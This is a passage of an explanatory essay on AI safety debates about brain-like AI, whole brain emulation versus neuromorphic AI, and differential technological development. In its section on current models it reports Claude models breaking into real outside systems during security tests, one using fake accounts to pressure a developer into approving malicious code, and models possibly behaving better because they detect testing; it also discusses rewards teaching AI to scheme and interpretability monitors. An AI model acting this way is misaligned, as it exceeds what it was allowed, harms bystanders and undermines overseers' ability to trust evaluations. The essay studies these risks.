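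Steven Byrnes, a physicist who turned to AI safety, has developed the most detailed version of this reply. His series of posts *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022) divides the brain into two systems. The larger one includes the cortex and learns nearly everything it knows during a person's life. The smaller one, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains drives that the genes specify, such as hunger, pain and the instincts behind friendship and guilt. The smaller system supplies the rewards that determine what the larger one learns to want. Cannell's account of the brain as a universal learner makes a similar division.

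On this view, engineers could copy the brain's learning system without its drives. Byrnes expects them to, because the learning system is what makes a machine useful, and they can replace the drives with their own reward signal. The result could be as capable as a person but indifferent to others, since psychopaths show that human intelligence can exist without ordinary compassion.

Byrnes still held this view in 2025. In *Foom & Doom*, he argued that today's language models are a poor guide to brain-like AI because they pick up much of their humanlike behavior by imitating human writing, whereas a brain-like learner would get its goals mainly from rewards. In another 2025 post, he argued that rewards based only on visible behavior, which he calls behaviorist rewards, would teach such a machine to scheme. If its makers punish it whenever they catch it stealing, it can learn either not to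 steal or not to get caught, since both would avoid punishment. Human social instincts seem to respond partly to what people are thinking, and Byrnes has been trying to work out how, so that engineers could build something similar.

Patrick Mineault and colleagues drew a more hopeful conclusion from neuroscience in *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024). Humans are the only known agents with general intelligence, and they usually cope well with unfamiliar situations, explore without killing themselves, understand what others mean and cooperate. The paper attributes these abilities to the brain's architecture and learning algorithms, and proposes that safety researchers study and copy them. Its suggestions include training AI on recordings of brain activity, inferring the brain's own reward functions, and using neuroscientists' methods to study the internal workings of artificial neural networks.

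The two positions conflict less than their tone suggests. Mineault and colleagues want researchers to find the mechanisms behind human safety and copy them on purpose, and Byrnes wants the same for social instincts. But he denies that copying the cortex would automatically copy those mechanisms. His argument depends on engineers being able to copy the brain's learning system without its drives. If the cortex itself contained much of what makes people care about one another, a copy of it would be safer than he expects, but nobody has built a machine that could test this.

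### The evidence from current models

Large language models can be used to test the broader claim about opaque AI, though not the claim about brain copies. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the AI company Anthropic examined four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. It judged the behavior misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. The models did not try to hide their actions. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic identified two underlying faults, motivated reasoning and a willingness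 to do harm to complete a narrow task.

In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organizations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code.

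These cases support a modest version of the safety claim. Anthropic's training had produced models that usually behaved well but sometimes put the task ahead of the people they harmed. The testers had asked for hacking and switched off the usual safeguards, so the models were not pursuing a secret goal of their own. But nobody had asked them to attack bystanders, and Anthropic had not wanted a model that would.

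No one can yet read a model's goals directly from its network. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026) wrote that Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, had turned from its long-term aim of fully understanding their mechanisms toward work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Tools that translate internal activity into text have proved useful enough for Anthropic to build monitors on them, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defense. The need for these tools is growing because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explained a similar change of direction by Google DeepMind's team in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Some existing explanations may also be illusory. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux,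 Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that several popular methods can produce plausible explanations of untrained networks, whose connections are still random.

MIRI still holds that minds can be understood in principle. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, from the online material for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that researchers are far from understanding intelligence but gives four reasons to think it can be understood: scientists who declared something ineffable have usually been wrong, intelligence shows structure and regularities, much that is still unexplained about human intelligence ought to be explainable, and researchers have already made some progress. Yudkowsky took the same position against the enthusiast in 2008. It implies that research could end the ignorance that the safety claim describes, but it gives no reason to think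 this will happen in time.

The best evidence against the safety claim is that developers can often correct a model's behavior without a theory of how it works. AI companies commonly ask people to compare a model's answers, then train the model to give answers like the ones people preferred. This makes models better at following instructions and more likely to refuse dangerous requests, even though nobody can say exactly what the training changed inside the network. Trial and error, which made networks capable, can evidently also improve their behavior, as long as someone can score it.

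How much this shows about more powerful systems depends on whether a system that scores well also has good goals. People can reward only behavior they see and know how to judge, but the tank story is about a failure nobody had thought to look for. The same question has come up over the Mythos 5 incident. Newer Claude models behaved better in follow-up tests, and XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the UK institute disagree about whether they improved because of better training or because they detected that they were being tested.

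## Whether brain research would produce partial copies before faithful ones

Developers who can't reliably choose the goals of a machine they don't understand might start instead with a mind whose goals they already know. In section 11 of the 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky considered one such proposal, which was to scan individual humans into computers neuron by neuron before anyone built AI, make them gradually smarter, and leave the problem of superhuman intelligence to them. He asked whether this was possible before asking whether it was desirable, to avoid getting attached to an option that didn't exist. He concluded that AI would almost certainly come first.

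### Yudkowsky's argument about the order

Yudkowsky first argued that a faithful simulation of a brain needs considerably more computing power than the brain itself has, because it must reproduce all the accidents of biology that affect how the brain processes information. People who write an AI for ordinary computers can leave those accidents out.

He thought the most likely way to scan a brain in enough detail was molecular nanotechnology, machinery that builds things atom by atom. The same machinery could probably make a desktop computer with more processing power than all living human brains combined, so anyone who could scan a brain would have plenty of hardware for AI. Scanning would also improve gradually, so for some years before the first upload, researchers would have extremely detailed pictures of neural circuits at work and would presumably be trying hard to understand them.

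The last step was making the scanned person smarter, which requires knowing in detail what the brain's parts do and how they contribute to intelligence. It also endangers the person's sanity, since a change in the balance of the brain's signaling chemicals can trigger schizophrenia. Yudkowsky argued that by the time anyone could scan and safely upgrade a human being, the world would have "overwhelmingly more computing power" than AI requires, and probably far better cognitive science than it requires. He concluded that somebody would already have used them to build an AI.

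Yudkowsky compared the plan to inflating a living bird to the size of a Boeing 747. Building a 747 from scratch is hard, but engineers who start from a bird still have to learn aerodynamics, because they can't reshape the bird without knowing what keeps it in the air. He thought it would be easier to build the airplane first and then have it upgrade the bird. This analogy differs from his story about feathers and beaks, in which the inventors failed because they copied only a bird's appearance. Here the engineers start with a bird that already flies, and the difficulty lies in changing it.

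The argument is therefore weaker against someone who only wants to run an unmodified copy of a person. That project still needs the hardware and the scans, but not the understanding that upgrading requires. Scans alone may not provide much of that understanding. Biologists published a wiring diagram of the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* in 1986, and decades later they still couldn't faithfully simulate the whole animal. Neuroscientists might also have detailed pictures of human circuits for decades without learning how to build a mind from them. The link to nanotechnology was also doubtful. Yudkowsky noted that Ralph Merkle had suggested in 1989 that better versions of existing methods, such as electron microscopy, might be enough, and neuroscientists have since mapped brain tissue with electron microscopes.

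Yudkowsky called it "exceedingly unlikely" that uploads would come first, but he was less sure which route was safer. He granted that a nice human starts out with all the moral complexity that a friendly decision requires, but programmers can design an AI for stable self-improvement with large safety margins, which natural selection did not do for the brain. He did not claim strong confidence that Friendly AI was either easier or safer than enhancing people, and wrote that he might switch jobs if someone found a better technique. But he would not stop work on Friendly AI to wait for enhanced humans, because waiting could be fatal if AI was easier than enhancement, even though it would do no harm if AI was much harder.

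### How the warning narrowed to brain-like AI

The 2008 argument was that some kind of AI would arrive before uploads. Over the next few years, people in and around the institute began to worry more specifically that work on emulation would itself produce neuromorphic AI.

In *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, Salamon (2011) writes that the vast majority of participants in a workshop at the 2009 Singularity Summit believed emulation would be a safer route to advanced AI. One participant recalled that Yudkowsky and Hanson were both among those who hoped emulation would come first, and that the only dissenters were people who were building AI but not working on Friendly AI.

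In her talk, Salamon used an arms race to explain the appeal of emulation. She put the American lead in building the nuclear bomb at four years. A country with the same lead in emulation could run its emulated researchers at a thousand times human speed, giving them four thousand years of thinking time to work on safety. Computers would also seem to improve very slowly to these researchers. Yudkowsky had worried that better hardware would let people build AI by brute force before they understood it. Salamon expected fast emulations to have the opposite incentive, to work out a theory, because they would have much more thinking time for each unit of computing power.

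She also considered which of emulation's three inputs anyone could speed up. Hardware was hard to speed up, and engineers were already automating brain imaging. More research money might help computational neuroscience, the most likely bottleneck, but that is also the input most useful to builders of brain-like AI.

Muehlhauser and Salamon's 2011 *Intelligence Explosion analysis draft* stated that engineers need not understand a brain's detailed operation to reproduce it on a computer. In a later draft that year, they described emulation as mostly a matter of scaling up existing microscopy and simulation. They thought this might make emulation an engineering problem, with a more predictable date than de novo AI, for which nobody knew what groundwork was necessary. A reader objected that only the *latest* plausible date for emulation was more predictable, since an unexpected advance could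 always bring it forward. Deep learning has since proved the same reader right that people might create an opaque AI before they understood general intelligence, and right to doubt the draft's assumption that AI would require reverse engineering the brain.

These passages are about when emulation might arrive and how hard it would be. The warning about partial copies is much clearer in the institute's short report on a two-day workshop after the 2011 Singularity Summit. The participants thought neuromorphic AI was likely to come before emulation. Their collective best guess was that humanity should not accelerate emulation-related technology. The deciding consideration was that a push would, if anything, bring superintelligence sooner and leave less time to prepare. They put the chance of a good outcome at only about 14 percent if de novo AI came first, and they acknowledged many shortcomings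 in how they had collected these opinions.

When the institute published the report, one reader asked whether the timing argument counted equally against speeding up de novo AI. Someone agreed in a reply, and pointed out that Yudkowsky's chapter and Muehlhauser and Salamon's 2012 chapter had both explicitly recommended against that. In their own summary of the report and the 2012 chapter, the first reader then listed three possible policies: favor the parts of emulation research that help neuromorphic AI least, favor Friendly AI over AI in general, or enhance human intelligence.

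Another reader didn't see why neuromorphic AI should come first. Simulated neurons would exist before whole simulated brains, but arranging them into a mind might be as hard as arranging transistors into one. The answer was that evolution had already optimized neurons for producing intelligence, that the brain offers a working example of how to connect them, and that researchers could simulate its simpler subsystems long before the whole. This answer is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's claim that copying the brain without understanding it is the hardest route to AI. If that claim is right, half-finished brain research shouldn't be so dangerous. The two positions are consistent only if researchers learn how the subsystems work in the course of emulation research, as Yudkowsky had assumed in 2008.

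Bostrom gave the most explicit sequence in 2014, in The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*. He wrote that before technology could produce an emulation that preserved a person's beliefs, desires and personality, it would probably produce a cruder one with a "distorted human-ish mind". He expected the research to lead to neuromorphic AI even earlier. Eth reports that Bostrom considered neuromorphic AI less safe than either emulation or de novo AI, because it would be messier than de novo AI and lack an emulation's human motives.

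Few mainstream AI researchers shared the assumption that emulation was a serious route to human-level AI. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* cites a survey in which Bostrom and Vincent Müller asked which research approaches might contribute most to human-level AI. Whole brain emulation was included by 46 percent of participants at conferences on artificial general intelligence, but by none of the respondents from the 100 most cited authors in AI.

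### When a push for emulation would help

Yudkowsky's chapter contains an early version of what Bostrom called differential technological development, or trying to change the order in which technologies arrive. A small group can speed up a protective technology by itself, but slowing a dangerous one takes most people's cooperation, and halting it tends to take everyone's. Yudkowsky therefore advised people to ask which technologies they could realistically speed up or slow down, and which they wanted first. Emulation is a difficult case because the same research may speed up both the technology people want and the one they fear.

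Some invented numbers show what the decision depends on. Suppose that without a push for emulation, the risk of catastrophe from advanced AI is 50 percent. If a push yields emulation first, the risk falls to 30 percent, and if it yields neuromorphic AI first, the risk rises to 70 percent. Let *n* be the chance that the push yields neuromorphic AI first. The overall risk with a push is then

0.7*n* + 0.3(1 − *n*) = 0.3 + 0.4*n*,

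which is below 50 percent only when *n* is less than one half. A funder who accepts these figures should support the push only if neuromorphic AI would win less than half the time.

The 30 percent has to include the risk from any AI that people or emulations build afterward. Salamon did not regard emulation as a stable end point, and Bostrom also stressed that a second transition would follow it. If emulation carries a 10 percent risk and the AI that follows carries 22 percent, the total is 1 − (0.9 × 0.78), or about 30 percent. But if the later AI carries a 40 percent risk, the total for emulation is 46 percent, and the push then helps only if neuromorphic AI would come first less than about 17 percent of the time.

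People who discussed the workshop report disagreed about that later risk. One argued that emulation wouldn't obviously improve the odds for safety, because it would give more thinking time to everyone, including those racing to build unsafe AI. Another replied that whoever dominated emulation would already have most of what AI could offer and would have no strong reason to hurry. The first answered that people might hurry anyway, out of "natural stupidity". Salamon's four thousand years are available only if the leaders keep their lead and use it for safety.

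Eth thought the choice of research could affect *n*. He argued for developing emulation first, and proposed concentrating on nanoscale neural probes, tiny devices that record activity inside and between cells. A faithful emulation needs information at that scale, whereas neuromorphic AI could be built with less detail, so better probes should help emulation more. This is a sensible attempt to find an exception to Salamon's problem, but probes that reveal more about neurons will also help people who want only the brain's general methods, and nobody has measured which group would gain more.

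### Hanson's case for starting early

Hanson worried instead about which of emulation's three requirements would be ready last: scanners, models of how brain cells behave, or fast computers. He argued that if computers are last, the first emulations will be slow and expensive and will improve as hardware does, giving everyone time to adjust. If cell models are last, fast computers will already be cheap, so whoever first gets the models right could run huge numbers of emulations almost at once. In his blog post "Bad Emulation Advance", Hanson therefore favored early progress on cell modeling over faster hardware.

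Hanson wanted cell modeling early because it would make the arrival of emulations more gradual. This is nearly the opposite of the institute's advice. Its workshop advised against speeding up emulation technology, mainly because that would bring superintelligence sooner, and cell modeling is part of the computational neuroscience that Salamon thought would also speed up brain-like AI. Hanson and the workshop could both be right about the effects they described. The choice would then depend on whether a sudden transition to emulation is more dangerous than having less time to prepare for superintelligence.

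The dispute had a practical application when LessWrong readers discussed whether to donate to OpenWorm, a volunteer project to simulate *C. elegans* in software. Hanson's argument was a reason to contribute. The reason against, as one participant explained, was that an extremely intelligent neuromorphic AI would probably be terrible unless its makers had carefully given it good goals. Both considerations seem remote for a worm with 302 neurons, since a better simulation of it would be a small step toward modeling human cells and an even smaller one toward an intelligent machine.

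A commenter in an earlier discussion described how emulation might come first. Researchers might emulate a small mammal's brain, weighing about one gram, at a thousandth of its natural speed, which takes roughly a million times less computing power than running a human brain in real time. The demonstration might persuade a military to spend billions. If programmers couldn't make the simulation more efficient, human emulation would have to wait about two decades for better computers, and AI researchers could use the neuroscience during that time. If they could make it far more efficient, human emulation might follow within a few years. On this account, the danger from partial copies depends on the time between a convincing animal emulation and a human one.

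Bostrom's sequence also assumes that a partly understood brain is useful, so that each step toward a faithful copy yields something that works. A comment in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* instead compared emulation to stealing an advanced civilization's nanotechnology from a locked store. Better lock picks get the thieves nothing until the lock opens, and then they get all of it. If brains are like this, partial progress will produce nothing dangerous, but success will come as a shock.

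### Brain maps after language models

Brain mapping has advanced far since then. In October 2024, the FlyWire consortium published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. In April 2025, the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimeter of mouse visual cortex, with about 200,000 cells and 523 million connections. The researchers had recorded the activity of about 75,000 of those neurons while the mouse watched videos. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and more than a million times the volume of the mouse sample.

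Neuroscientists have also used the fly's wiring diagram to build a computer model of its brain. Although they gave every neuron the same simple electrical behavior, the model often correctly predicts which cells help the fly respond to the taste of sugar. As Bostrom expected, this partial copy arrived before a faithful one. But it hasn't led to more capable AI, so it supports his prediction about crude copies but not yet his prediction about spillover. So far, AI has helped brain mapping more than the reverse. Neural networks traced most of the fly's neurons through the microscope images, and people corrected their mistakes.

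Some people who follow both fields still have this worry. Shulman (2023), in *Comment on ‘We have to upgrade’*, wrote that understanding pieces of the brain, such as the algorithms of cortical columns, could let someone build AI inspired by neuroscience before anyone emulates a specific person. Cortical columns are small groups of cells that many neuroscientists regard as repeated units of the cortex. He thought emulation was a relatively promising project for early advanced AI to help with, whereas Salamon and others had hoped emulation would come before such AI.

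Forecasts that advanced AI will arrive sooner have also renewed interest in speeding up emulation. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), the program for a meeting in Oxford, mentions concerns that the necessary neuroscience might make AI more capable without making it safer, but reports no consensus about them. The organizers thought emulation could help only if advanced AI was not extremely close, a concerted effort could speed emulation up significantly, and doing so introduced no other risks or ethical problems. A year later, Foresight Institute's *Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (2024) included "lo-fi approaches" among its topics. These give up some fidelity in the hope of producing a usable emulation sooner, so their supporters are deliberately pursuing the imperfect copies that Bostrom expected to appear along the way.

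Language models have made much of the original question moot. Yudkowsky was right that people would build powerful AI before they could upload anyone, but they needed only large networks, text and computing power, not the knowledge that emulation requires. Nobody has tested the claim that brain research would produce partial copies before faithful ones, because no one has come close to having what a human emulation needs.

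The practical stakes are also smaller now. Suppose, in the earlier example, that AI descended from language models has a 90 percent chance of coming first whatever neuroscientists do, and carries the same 50 percent risk of catastrophe. A push for emulation can then affect only the remaining 10 percent of cases. The total risk would fall to 48 percent if the push always produced emulation first in those cases, and rise to 52 percent if it always produced neuromorphic AI first. Brain research could still matter by giving developers ideas for improving the AI they already have.

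The question would become important again if governments halted the development of more powerful AI, as MIRI wants. MIRI's views on enhancement have changed since 2008. In a January 2024 strategy update, it reported that Yudkowsky and Soares thought humanity should not attempt to solve alignment at its current level of ability. They wanted people to pursue cognitive enhancement first, for example through uploading, and leave alignment to the smarter people who resulted. A long halt might give researchers the decades they need to develop emulation, but it would also give them time to work on neuromorphic AI. Governments that adopted this plan would have to stop people from building AI modeled on the brain's circuits while letting neuroscientists study those circuits for emulation.
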